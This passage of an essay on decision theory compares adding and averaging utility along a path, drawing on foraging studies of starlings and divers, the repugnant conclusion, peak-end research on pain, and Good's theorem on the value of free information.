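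The ratio rule avoids this burden but has its own oddity. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin, which takes no time. Tails leads to one node at 0. Heads leads to a choice between one node at 7 and nine nodes at 6. If she plans on the 7, her expected sum is 3.5 and her expected number of nodes is 1, so the ratio is 3.5. If she plans on the nine 6s, the expected sum is 27 and the expected number of nodes is 5, so the ratio is 5.4. By this rule, she should therefore plan on the 6s. Yet if the choice were the whole problem, the 7 would have the higher ratio.

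Here the ranking depends on a branch that the agent has already avoided by the time she chooses. This violates the independence axiom, which the average rule satisfies because it takes the expected value of a number attached to each path. The dependence is hard to justify if she tosses the coin only once. But if she tosses again whenever a path ends, taking the 7 brings her back to the coin after a single node, and half of all tosses lead to a 0, so staying at 6 for nine nodes gives her more utility per node on average.

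To make this choice on the spot, she only needs to know the best ratio for the whole tree, which is 5.4. Subtracting it from the utility at every node, as in the method of the moved zero point, leaves 1.6 for the 7 and a total of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for the nine 6s. She can then apply backward induction to these differences without remembering her path.

### How long to stay in a patch

An animal that feeds in one patch after another is in this position. Under Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976, it should leave a patch when its intake rate there falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat" (quoted in Dunning 1988, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*). That average includes the time spent travelling between patches. The theorem assumes that a patch yields less and less as the animal feeds there.

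*Optimal diving* (Houston, Fayet and McNamara, 2025) defines the rate as the expected energy from one cycle of travelling and feeding, divided by the cycle's expected duration. This is the ratio rule with time instead of the number of nodes. The zero point moves to the highest attainable rate, R*, so in each type of patch the best plan maximises the energy gained minus R* times the time used.

An example shows how this differs from averaging each trip separately. Rich and poor patches are equally common, and reaching either takes two minutes. A rich patch yields 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of food in successive minutes, and a poor one yields 5, 3 and 1.

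| | Minutes in rich patch | Minutes in poor patch | Food from one of each | Time for both trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | 4 | 1 | 33 | 9 minutes |
| Average rule, each trip a path | 3 | 2 | 32 | 9 minutes |

The best overall rate is 33/9, or about 3.7 units a minute. To achieve it, an animal stays for a fourth minute in a rich patch, which yields 4 units and so beats the overall rate, but not for a second minute in a poor patch, which yields only 3. An animal that maximises each trip's average does the opposite. It leaves the rich patch after three minutes, because a fourth would lower that trip's rate from 4.8 to 4.67, and stays for a second minute in the poor patch, because this raises that trip's rate from 1.67 to 2.

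Houston and colleagues extend the theorem to animals that dive for food and must recover at the surface. Each extra minute under water adds more recovery time than the one before. If another minute of feeding adds a minute of recovery, it has to bring in twice R* to be worthwhile. A diver can therefore do best by surfacing while its rate of gain is still constant or even rising. Houston and colleagues cite a study of Adélie penguins in which 20% of dives ended while the rate of gain was rising.

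Animals follow the theorem only roughly. According to *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, they are more willing to accept small rewards when alternatives are harder to reach, as the theorem predicts. But in most studies, including those of humans, other primates and rodents, they stay in patches too long. This doesn't show that they average trip by trip, because in the example above, an animal that did so would stay too long in poor patches but leave rich ones too early.

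### Which average starlings follow

Biologists have argued since 1981 about whether foragers should maximise the ratio of expected food to expected time or the expected ratio of food to time. If each trip for food is a path, the first is the ratio rule and the second is the average rule. Critics of the expected ratio said that it ignores what else an animal could do with its time. Bateson and Kacelnik tested which rule describes the choices of six wild-caught starlings.

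The birds pecked at coloured keys for food. One colour stood for a standard option that stayed the same throughout an experiment. The other stood for an adjusting option, which had a single delay and which the experimenters changed in small steps. In each block of ten trials, a bird first had eight trials with only one key lit, four for each option, and then two free choices. If it chose the standard option twice, the adjusting option improved by one second or one unit of food. If it chose the adjusting option twice, that option got worse by the same step. Over at least 22 daily sessions, the adjusting option should settle where the bird finds the two equally good. A 40-second pause always followed the food.

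Bateson and Kacelnik first checked the method with a standard whose value they knew, five units of food after 20 seconds. The adjusting option settled at an average of 5.22 units when they varied the amount and 21.77 seconds when they varied the delay, both close to the standard.

In the second experiment, the standard was a gamble that gave five units after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. Under the ratio rule only the mean delay matters, so the gamble is as good as a fixed delay of 31.5 seconds. The average rule averages the rates of the individual trials, so the short delay, at two units a second, contributes much more than the long one. If only the delay counts as time, the expected rate is ½ × (5/2.5 + 5/60.5), or about 1.04 units a second, the same as for a fixed delay of 4.8 seconds.

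In the third experiment, the gamble gave two units of food after 5 or 20 seconds, and the adjusting option gave a variable amount after 20 seconds. In both experiments, the predictions also depend on whether the birds take the feeding time and the pause into account.

| Time that counts | Delay, ratio rule | Delay, average rule | Amount, ratio rule | Amount, average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 31.5 s | 20.65 s | 2.28 units | 2.32 units |
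| Delay and feeding | 31.5 s | 8.46 s | 3.20 units | 4.64 units |
| Delay only | 31.5 s | 4.80 s | 3.20 units | 5.00 units |
| **Observed mean** | 5.61 s | 5.61 s | 4.25 units | 4.25 units |

The delay settled at a mean of 5.61 seconds, which does not differ significantly from 4.80. All six birds settled below 8.46 seconds, far less than the 31.5 seconds predicted by the ratio rule. Bateson and Kacelnik then fixed the delay at each bird's mean and gave the birds about 360 free choices each. The birds chose the gamble between 42% and 58% of the time, so they treated the two options as nearly equal.

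The evidence from varying the amount is weaker. In the second experiment, four of the six birds kept choosing the gamble however much food the other option offered, and Bateson and Kacelnik did not analyse this part. The average rule had predicted that the birds would settle at about 21 units, which may be more than a starling can eat at once. The third experiment therefore used smaller amounts, and all the birds settled. Their mean of 4.25 units is closest to the average rule's prediction of 4.64. Bateson and Kacelnik report that this mean differs significantly from every prediction of the ratio rule, but their published test covers only predictions of 2.32 or less and omits the ratio rule's prediction of 3.20.

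The birds' choices might also reflect discounting, in which food loses value the longer it takes to arrive. Bateson and Kacelnik cite a formula that the psychologist Mazur fitted to data from pigeons, with K close to 1. In it, an amount A after a delay of D seconds has the value A / (1 + KD). With K = 1 and equal weights for the two delays, the formula predicts 5.62 seconds in the second experiment and 4.5 units in the third, closer to the observed means than the predictions of the average rule with delay only. Bateson and Kacelnik did not fit K to their starlings, and six birds are too few to separate such similar predictions. The results count strongly against the ratio rule, but they can't show that the birds compute an average rate for each trial.

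Whatever the mechanism, it left the birds in the laboratory indifferent between a certain delay of 5.61 seconds and a gamble that yielded a third less food per minute. Both options gave the same amount of food per trial, but a trial with the certain delay lasted about 52 seconds from start to finish, while a trial with the gamble lasted about 78 seconds on average. These figures allow one second for the first peck, as Bateson and Kacelnik do in their calculations.

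A very short memory doesn't explain this, because a bird that remembered only its last experience of each option would have driven the certain delay up to about 60 seconds. Bateson and Kacelnik see no obvious advantage in the birds' rule. They suggest that it may do the birds little harm in the wild, where the two rules give similar results as long as food rarely arrives after a very short time.

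## Incentives to prolong or end a sequence

An agent who can choose when her path ends will often stop at different points under the two rules. An adder continues if the remaining nodes sum to more than zero, and an averager continues if their average is above her average so far. Suppose successive nodes have utilities 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 and −2. The adder stops after the 2 or after the 0, since the 0 doesn't change her total. The averager stops after the 10, because every later node would lower her average. If the nodes are −10, −8, −6, −4 and −2 instead, the adder stops as soon as she can, while the averager continues to the end because each node is better than those before it.

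The average rule rewards ending a good sequence at its best and prolonging a bad one as long as it is improving. Most philosophical argument about the two rules concerns lives, where each stage of a life is a node.

### Long dull lives

The total rule ranks eleven stages at utility 1 above a single stage at 10, but subtracting 2 from every stage reverses the ranking. Even at 0.01 each, 1,001 stages would outrank the single stage. Schwarz replies that it is "surely not irrational to prefer the short and happy life". He also objects to the moral version. If moral value lies in the well-being of each stage, and the choice affects nobody else, then a person is morally required to choose the long, barely tolerable life, which he finds incredible.

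In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, and held that its life, if long enough, would be worth more than the best human life. In Roger Crisp's version, from *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), a soul chooses between the life of the composer Haydn and that of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as one likes. If each of Haydn's 77 years were worth 100 and each of the oyster's 0.01, the two lives would have equal total value when the oyster reached the age of 770,000.

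An adder might answer that our reaction to the case is unreliable because nobody can imagine 770,000 years. That answer doesn't apply to Schwarz's example, which has only eleven stages. But his example is also milder, and he claims only that it is permissible to prefer the single 10.

The adder could also say that someone with this preference has set the zero of her utility scale in the wrong place. If she would not give up the 10 for any number of dull stages, then a dull stage is worth nothing to her. But she may still prefer a dull stage to no further stage. Many people would probably have both preferences, but an adder cannot, because any utility above zero adds up to more than 10 if it is repeated often enough.

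### Averaging and misery

The average rule ranks the happy life above the dull one, however long the dull one lasts. It has difficulties with bad lives. In Schwarz's example, a long run of stages at −10 has a higher average than a single stage at −11, even though fifty such stages total −500. The rule also gives someone who has just lived through a stage at −11 a reason to carry on, because 99 further stages at −10 would raise her average to −10.01, but they would also lower her total from −11 to −1,001.

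Another of his cases starts from a happy life of six stages at 10.

| Added at the end | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 10 |
| One stage at −5 | 55 | 7.86 |
| One stage at 3 | 63 | 9 |
| Three stages at 3 | 69 | 7.67 |

Suppose a sequence already has six stages at 10. An agent who maximizes average utility would rather add nothing, but if she must add either one miserable stage at −5 or three tolerable stages at 3, she picks the miserable one. A single 3 lowers the average less than a single −5 does, but three 3s lower it more, to about 7.67 rather than 7.86. She would even accept a single stage at −6 over the three 3s, since the average would still be about 7.71.

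A reader of Jacobs's post on *timeline utilitarianism* raised the population version of the first difficulty, which is that adding bad lives improves a negative average if they are better than that average. He advised against any kind of average, including the median, "without special care for negative cases". One could average a path's utilities when their total is positive and add them when it is negative. This rule ranks the single −11 above the long run of −10s, but it doesn't help with the six 10s, where every average in the table is positive.

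Jacobs's post also distinguishes averaging over the people alive at one moment from averaging over the moments of a timeline. Another reader shows how much this matters with a case in which the same people could live close together in time or far apart, with equally long and equally good lives. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each lives 80 years at a utility of 1 a year, and somebody is alive in every year of the timeline.

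| Over people at each moment | Over moments | All within 100 years | Spread over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Add | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Add | Average | 800 | 8 |
| Average | Add | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average | Average | 1 | 1 |

The reader felt drawn to adding in both places but strongly preferred the spread-out timeline, which is better only under the rule in the third row. He suspected that a bias against extinction might explain this. The usual debate between total and average utilitarianism is between the rules in the first and third rows. Jacobs expects people who care most about the quality of life to average over time instead, and thinks adding naturally leads to the wish to abolish death.

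### Adding above a critical level

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend a view about populations that lies between adding and averaging. They set a positive critical level of well-being, and adding a person below that level makes the world worse, even if her life is worth living. We can apply the view to the stages of one life by subtracting a constant c from the value of each stage before adding. This resembles the moved zero point of the ratio rule, except that c doesn't depend on the agent's options.

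With the critical level c set at 2, Schwarz's single stage at 10 totals 8 and his eleven stages at 1 total −11, so the single stage wins, as it did when he shifted the scale. But a defender of the critical level would say that c is a substantive judgement about which stages make a life better, not an arbitrary choice of zero.

The problem of the long dull life then recurs at a higher level of utility. With c at 2, 81 stages at 2.1 come to 8.1, which is more than 8. This is easier to accept if a stage at 2.1 is fairly good, which is a reason to set c high. But a high c means that many pleasant stages lower a life's score. With c still at 2, a single stage of misery at −8 comes to −10 and ranks above eleven mildly pleasant stages at 1, which come to −11. Neither the total rule nor the average rule has this result.

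Nebel (2019), in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, doubts that a critical level for one person's own good is coherent. A life below that level could have positive value yet be worse for the person than no life, and it is hard to see in what sense its value would then be positive. Blackorby and his co-authors define zero without reference to non-existence, as the value on which good and bad lives converge as they become shorter. Nebel replies that a life shortened almost to nothing would then have a value near zero, below the critical level, so it would be worse for the person than no life at all, although the two hardly differ.

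This reply works against a charge that applies once per life, but if the charge is c for every year, it shrinks along with the life and the jump disappears. One can also say that a year at 1 could be positive because it is better than a year of dreamless sleep. But then dreamless sleep, at 0, makes a life worse for as long as the sleep lasts, which is hard to believe of an ordinary night.

The level could also rise with age. A reader pointed Jacobs to a theory by Vanessa Kosoy that adds up a person's utility and subtracts a penalty that grows over her lifespan. For example, if the nth stage lost n/10, a life with every stage at 1 would gain nothing from its tenth stage and could never total more than 4.5, while a single stage at 10 would be worth 9.9. The long dull life would then be worth less than the single stage however long it lasted, but the rule also implies that a person content at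 1 should want to stop after nine or ten stages.

### Valuing the sequence as a whole

On Schwarz's own view, an agent simply prefers some sequences to others. She can rank the short happy life above any number of dull stages, and three tolerable stages above one miserable one. Because her preferences may change along the way, he uses the ones she has at the first choice. He accepts that someone might have the averager's preferences, but denies that rationality requires them. For ethics, he suggests that utilitarians assign value to whole lives. He then asks why they should stop there, since value that can't be divided between times may not be divisible between people either.

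David Velleman's essay "Well-Being and Time" (1991) gives a reason for treating a life this way. Two lives can contain the same amounts of well-being in a different order. The sequences 2-5-8 and 8-5-2 both total 15 and average 5, but many people would prefer the first. Velleman argues that this is because later events can change what earlier ones contribute, not because later years carry more weight. Ten unhappy years of marriage may become the foundation of a happy one, or they may be wasted, ending in divorce followed by a happy second marriage. He thinks the first life is better, even though the years may feel the same in both.

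Valuing whole lives directly, without stage utilities, fits how people talk about their lives. It avoids every verdict Schwarz objects to, but only because it gives no general verdicts. Someone unsure whether she wants ten more dull years can't decide by working out how good each year would be. She has to compare the two whole lives, which may be what she finds difficult. A less radical option is to keep stage utilities but also count other features, such as improvement over time.

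### Mere addition within one life

Another argument leads to the long dull life without assuming that stages add up. It adapts Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, which concerns populations, by applying the welfare levels from Nebel's statement of the paradox to the years of a single life.

| Life | First year | Next 999 years | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | None | 100 | 100 |
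| A+ | 111 | 1 | 1,110 | 1.11 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

A+ seems better than A, because the first year is better and every added year is worth having. Z seems better than A+, because it lasts as long and contains more well-being, spread more evenly. If both judgements are right, and "better than" is transitive, then Z, a thousand years at 2, is better than A, one year at 100.

An averager rejects the first judgement. So does anyone who sets a critical level slightly above 1, although the level must exceed about 1.9 to rank A above Z. Someone who values whole sequences can instead reject the second judgement, because Z lacks the wonderful year. Parfit called a view of this kind perfectionism. It holds that losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if the change brings a great net benefit. The appeal to evenness is also weaker within a life than between people,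 because unevenness within a life leaves nobody worse off than anyone else.

Nebel's own paradox replaces length with the chance of existing. A couple can ensure that Sally exists and has a mediocre life, "painless but drab" (option Z). Or they can take a gamble, A, in which she has a wonderful life with probability p and otherwise never exists. A third option, A+, gives her an even better life with probability p and otherwise a life considerably worse than in Z, but still worth living. A+ seems better for Sally than A at any p. If p is tiny, Z seems better for her than A+, because only a reckless parent would accept almost certain discomfort for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of a wonderful life. So Z is better for her than A when p is small enough.

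That conclusion isn't repugnant in itself, as Nebel admits. But he derives from it the conclusion about populations that Parfit called repugnant, according to which a large enough number of mediocre lives is better than a smaller number of wonderful ones. He assumes, unrealistically and only to keep the numbers small, that a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life is worse for a person than a certain mediocre one. He then compares one wonderful life, Ann's, with mediocre lives for Bob, Cat and Dan:

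- It is equally good if Bob, Cat or Dan has the one wonderful life instead of Ann, so a lottery that picks one of the three to exist is as good as Ann's life.
- Each of the three has a one-in-three chance in this lottery, so a certain mediocre life is better for each of them.
- Whatever is better for everyone who might exist is better overall, at least where nobody risks being worse off than others.

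The three mediocre lives are therefore better than Ann's. With a smaller p, the same steps require more mediocre lives.

Perfectionism is less plausible when applied to chances than to lengths of life. A person who chooses one wonderful year over a thousand drab ones gets the wonderful year she wants. But in Sally's case, perfectionism would require her parents to prefer A+ to Z however small the chance of something wonderful, which Nebel calls absurd.

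Nebel considers dividing Sally's expected well-being by her probability of existing, a rule that John Harsanyi defended. This is a form of averaging, equivalent to the ratio rule for a path with either one node or none. It blocks the argument because, under it, a small chance of a wonderful life and otherwise nothing is worth as much as the wonderful life itself. But like other averages, it goes wrong with negative values. Suppose Sally could have a 0.1 probability of existing at −100 and otherwise not exist, or she could be certain to exist, at −110 with probability 0.1 and at −98 otherwise. Her expected well-being given that she exists is −100 in the first case and −99.2 in the second, so the rule favours the second, where she is certain to live in misery.

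The rule still goes wrong when it is restricted to prospects that aren't negative. Nebel describes two people, either of whom may not exist, and four equally likely states. Under the first option, only one person exists in each state, at level 19 in two states and level 1 in the other two, and each person exists in one state of each kind. Under the second option, the same person exists alone at level 20 in each of the first two states, and both people exist at level 2 in the other two. Whoever exists under the first option would be better off under the second. Yet each person's expected level, given existence, is 10 under the first option and (20 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 8 under the second, so the rule favours the first. Averaging within each state before weighting by probability would favour the second option, by 11 to 10. The rule reverses this ranking because it counts the states where both people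 exist twice.

Nebel has no solution and regards the argument as a paradox. He finds the claim that A+ is better for Sally than A the least plausible premise. Rejecting it may not be enough, because Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives an argument that doesn't use it. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting small probabilities solves the intrapersonal addition paradox*, defends the solution in her title. That solution casts doubt on the step from what is better for each person to what is better overall, because in a large population each person's chance of a wonderful life may be small enough to ignore, even though somebody is certain to have one.

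### Whether people add or average

Psychologists have studied how people judge experiences of different lengths, mostly unpleasant ones. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) write that a sum would usually be the best summary of an experience, but that people's judgements imply averaging. Psychologists call this duration neglect.

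*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 students (69%) chose the longer one. In a second run, without continuous ratings of discomfort, 24 of 37 did so. Anyone trying to minimise total pain would have chosen the shorter trial.

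The preference for the longer trial depended on the water feeling better at the end. Discomfort, on a scale from 0 to 14, was about 8.3 after a minute and fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose rating fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, five chose the longer trial and six chose the shorter one.

These choices count against adding, but averaging isn't the only alternative. Kahneman and his co-authors favour the peak-end rule, on which people judge an episode by its worst moment (or its best, if it was pleasant) and its last. They summarise an earlier experiment in which Varey and Kahneman asked people to judge somebody else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes, with higher numbers meaning more discomfort. People judged 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The third row of this table is added here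 for comparison.

| Ratings | Total | Average | Mean of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2-4-5-8 | 19 | 4.75 | 8 |

The average rule predicts that the extra 4 slightly improves the episode when it comes last. The peak-end rule predicts a large improvement when it comes last and none when it comes in the middle. In Varey and Kahneman's data, an unweighted combination of peak and end explained 94% of the variance in judgements, and duration added another 3%.

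The pattern also appears in hospitals. Redelmeier and Kahneman had patients rate their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the worst and final moments predicted how patients rated the procedure afterwards and a month later, while its duration had no significant effect. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman report a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctors held the instrument still at the end before removing it, which added a period of mild discomfort. These patients rated the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another colonoscopy.

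Judgements about whole lives resemble Schwarz's examples. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers named this effect after James Dean, the actor who died young. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued with some moderately bad years. Both results fit the average rule but not the total rule. However, the added years had a weaker effect in the middle of a life than at its end, whereas their position would not change an average.

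In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end measure and people's overall judgements. Duration had essentially no effect. The plain average of an experience predicted those judgements about as well as the peak-end measure did, although *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes the average as information that people retain but don't use. The similar correlations can't show whether people use the average, because an experience with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too.

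The two measures differ more clearly over longer periods. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews research on how people rate a whole day. In three national samples, the average weighted by duration predicted these ratings best, and people largely ignored how the day ended. Peak and end also predict judgements less well as time passes, and the change comes somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. Morewedge and colleagues found in 2009 that people take duration into account for experiences they know well, such as a ringing telephone.

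Some judgements about a life do not fit any rule that combines its nodes. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* finds that events after a person's death can change how people rate that person's life. Whole-sequence theories can account for this if the sequence includes those events.

None of these results shows that people would follow the average rule when deciding whether to go on. Someone who rates the shorter of two lives higher may be judging how good it was year by year, as one might call a weekend away better than a long holiday, without wanting the longer life to end early. The cold-water students did make a choice, but it was between two trials they remembered. Most could tell which trial had lasted longer, yet their choices correlated only 0.16 with their judgements of duration, against 0.80 with their judgements of overall discomfort. Kahneman and his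 co-authors call the choice a mistake, and doubt that the same students would have kept a hand in the water after the first minute if offered a dry towel.

The mistake leaves doctors with a dilemma. Few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain in order to remember a procedure more favorably. But the experiment suggests that patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one, and we usually trust people's choices more when they have tried both options. Kahneman and his co-authors doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count.

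## When averaging makes ignorance of bad outcomes attractive

Finding something out can also lengthen a path. A patient who has a test before choosing a treatment has an extra experience, which may be unpleasant if the result is bad. The average rule then seems to reward ignorance, because an unpleasant node can lower her average even if the test would help her. By a well-known theorem, however, someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by accepting free information before she decides.

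### Why free information never lowers expected utility

Suppose the walker in the Lake District can read the forecast in a free newspaper before deciding about her waterproof. Her case illustrates the theorem.

| | Forecast of rain (0.6) | Dry forecast (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the waterproof | 11.5 | 14 | 12.5 |
| Leave it at home | 9.5 | 17 | 12.5 |
| Read the forecast, then choose | 11.5 | 17 | 13.7 |

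The forecast lets her get the higher figure in each column instead of having to settle on one of the first two rows, so the last row can't be worse than either of them.

The general proof takes the same steps. Let P(e) be the probability of an answer e, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of an act a given that answer. Then

choosing now = max over a of [Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)]

looking first = Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)].

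Let a* be the best act without looking. After any answer e, the agent can still choose a*, so the best act given e is worth at least EU(a* | e). Multiplying by P(e) and summing over the answers shows that looking first is worth at least as much as choosing a* now. The two values are equal only if a* remains a best act after every answer with positive probability. Their difference is the instrumental value of the information, which is 1.2 for the forecast.

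In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that must use one tax regime for the whole country can't achieve a higher national income than one that picks the best regime for each state.

The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) draws attention to another forerunner, an article Hosiasson published in 1931.

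The information doesn't have to be reliable. Ahmed and Salow's example is a tip on a horse race, where a bet wins or loses $1. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse has a 60% chance of winning after a forecast win and a 30% chance after a forecast loss. Without the tip, the horse's chance is 45%, so it is best not to bet. Someone who hears the tip and bets only after a forecast win gains 10 cents on average (0.5 × $0.20). If the two percentages were swapped, she would gain just as much by betting only after a forecast loss. The theorem concerns expectations, so the tip may still mislead her in a particular race.

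The proof holds for any way of calculating a path's utility, including adding or averaging the utilities of its nodes, as long as the agent maximises expected utility and getting the information doesn't change the utility of any path. An agent that averages therefore has no reason to refuse information that doesn't add or change a node.

### What the theorem assumes

"Free" means that looking takes no money or time and loses no opportunities. Looking must also not change the results of later acts. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it can't be used later.

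Information can also make an outcome worse without physically changing it. In an example that Schwarz adapts in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she first reads a summary that names the villain, she will prefer the biography, so she does better to choose without reading it. A reader of Schwarz's post suggested treating the unspoilt novel as a different act from the spoilt one. That describes the case well, but the theorem still doesn't apply, because reading the summary then removes the best act from her options.

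Skyrms points out that the agent must also be certain that she will update her probabilities by conditionalising on what she learns, and that she will then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a mindworm to make her believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows has good reason to avoid the experiment. So does a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. But the agent doesn't have to learn anything for certain from the observation. Skyrms shows that it is enough if she trusts her later probabilities, so that if she knew now that she would later give rain a 70% chance, she would give it a 70% chance now.

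Ahmed and Salow give a case in which an agent meets these conditions but may not know what she has learnt. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, she learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, although the number is odd. Likewise, if the number is even, she thinks an odd one is twice as likely. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or the same price for a bet that returns $1 if it is even. She would buy neither bet without glancing, but a glance leads her to buy the losing one.

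She can't correct for this, because she doesn't know that "52 to 54" is exactly what she has learnt. If she did, she could work out that the hand points at 53. The example is controversial, because some philosophers hold that people can always tell what their evidence is. A glance might well also leave her more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours, and if she gave 53 a probability of 80%, she would buy the winning bet. Ahmed and Salow claim only that it isn't obvious how inexact perception works, and that the theorem is therefore less of a platitude than it seems.

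Other exceptions involve somebody who has predicted what the agent will do. In one of Schwarz's, a psychologist has put $1 into one of two boxes, the one she expects the agent to take if the agent has no reason to prefer either. The agent can read a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. If the agent reads the note, she will follow it and have a 90% chance of getting the dollar. If she doesn't read it, she can count on getting the dollar, because the psychologist has foreseen her choice. The proof fails here because it values the uninformed choice at 50 cents, which is what each box is worth to the agent before she knows which one she will take.

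This case assumes causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what an act indicates about things it can't affect, has its own exceptions. In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains a million dollars only if a predictor expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Skyrms adds an offer to peek into the opaque box first. The agent would take both boxes whatever she saw, so agreeing to peek is a sign that the opaque box is empty, and an evidential decision theorist declines.

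The theorem can also fail for agents who don't maximise expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) discusses Lara Buchak's theory, which allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, after multiplying it by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. The weight could be the square of that probability, for example. In a lottery with 100 tickets, a safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. A risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If utility is linear in money, the risky option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent prefers the safe one, which is worth 1,000.

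If she learnt that her ticket was one of the first 11, the risky option would be worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and she would switch to it. With any other ticket, the two options pay the same. Finding out whether her ticket is among the first 11 therefore gives her the same prospects as choosing the risky option now. She currently ranks that option lower, so she would rather not know.

According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Wakker proved in 1988 that this happens under any theory that violates the sure-thing principle, the principle that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. They assume that the agent foresees her later choices and can't bind herself to a plan.

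The ratio rule violates this principle too. In the earlier coin example, an agent who commits before the toss plans to take the nine nodes at 6, which gives a ratio of 5.4. If she sees heads first and treats the choice as a new problem, she takes the single node at 7, and the ratio falls to 3.5. She would therefore rather decide before seeing the coin, unless she can trust herself to keep subtracting 5.4 from every node's utility.

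Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, so its expected value is 2.5. Before deciding whether to bet, an agent can learn for free whether the coin "matches" an unrelated event, where heads matches the event happening and tails matches it not happening. She has no idea how likely the event is, so she allows it any probability from 0 to 1. Given a match, heads is as likely as the event happening, and given a mismatch, it is as likely as the event not happening. Either answer therefore leaves her with a probability of heads anywhere from 0 to 1. If she judges options by the worst case, she then refuses the bet and gets 0, which is 2.5 less than the bet's expected value before she learned the answer.

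Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) describe further cases of this kind in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, including some where an agent's probabilities obey the usual addition law for finitely many events but not for infinitely many.

None of these exceptions involves averaging along a path. The patient's test is closest to the crime novel, because what she learns affects how good her life is as well as what she can choose.

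### Giving the observation a node

As Wheeler summarises, defenders of the theorem usually reply that such apparent exceptions involve a hidden downside to learning, and that the agent can weigh this downside against the benefit of a better choice once it is made explicit. An observation node can make it explicit because the node has its own utility. The downside can be large enough to matter. According to Golman and Loewenstein, people often decline medical tests even when the result could guide their treatment and they would only have to tick a box while giving blood.

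Suppose a patient's path begins with two nodes worth 8 each. Her last node is worth 8 if she is healthy (probability 0.8) and 3 if she is ill. A test would detect the illness in time for a treatment that raises the last node from 3 to 5. Hearing the result adds a node, worth 8 if the news is good and 2 if it is bad.

| Plan | State | Probability | Path | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
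| No test | Healthy | 0.8 | 8-8-8 | 24 | 8 |
| No test | Ill | 0.2 | 8-8-3 | 19 | 6.33 |
| Test | Healthy | 0.8 | 8-8-8-8 | 32 | 8 |
| Test | Ill | 0.2 | 8-8-2-5 | 23 | 5.75 |

The expected total is 30.2 with the test and 23 without it, so an adder takes the test. The expected average is 7.55 with the test and 7.67 without it, so an averager refuses. If she is healthy, the test makes no difference to her average. If she is ill, it lowers her average from 6.33 to 5.75, because including the utility of 2 for hearing the news lowers the average by more than the 2 points gained from treatment raise it.

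To see what drives each verdict, let A be the expected average without looking. Let o be the expected utility of the observation node and G the instrumental gain, meaning the expected rise in the utility of the other nodes. Here o is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and G is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If every path has T nodes without looking and T + 1 with it, the expected total changes by o + G and the expected average changes by

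(o + G − A) / (T + 1).

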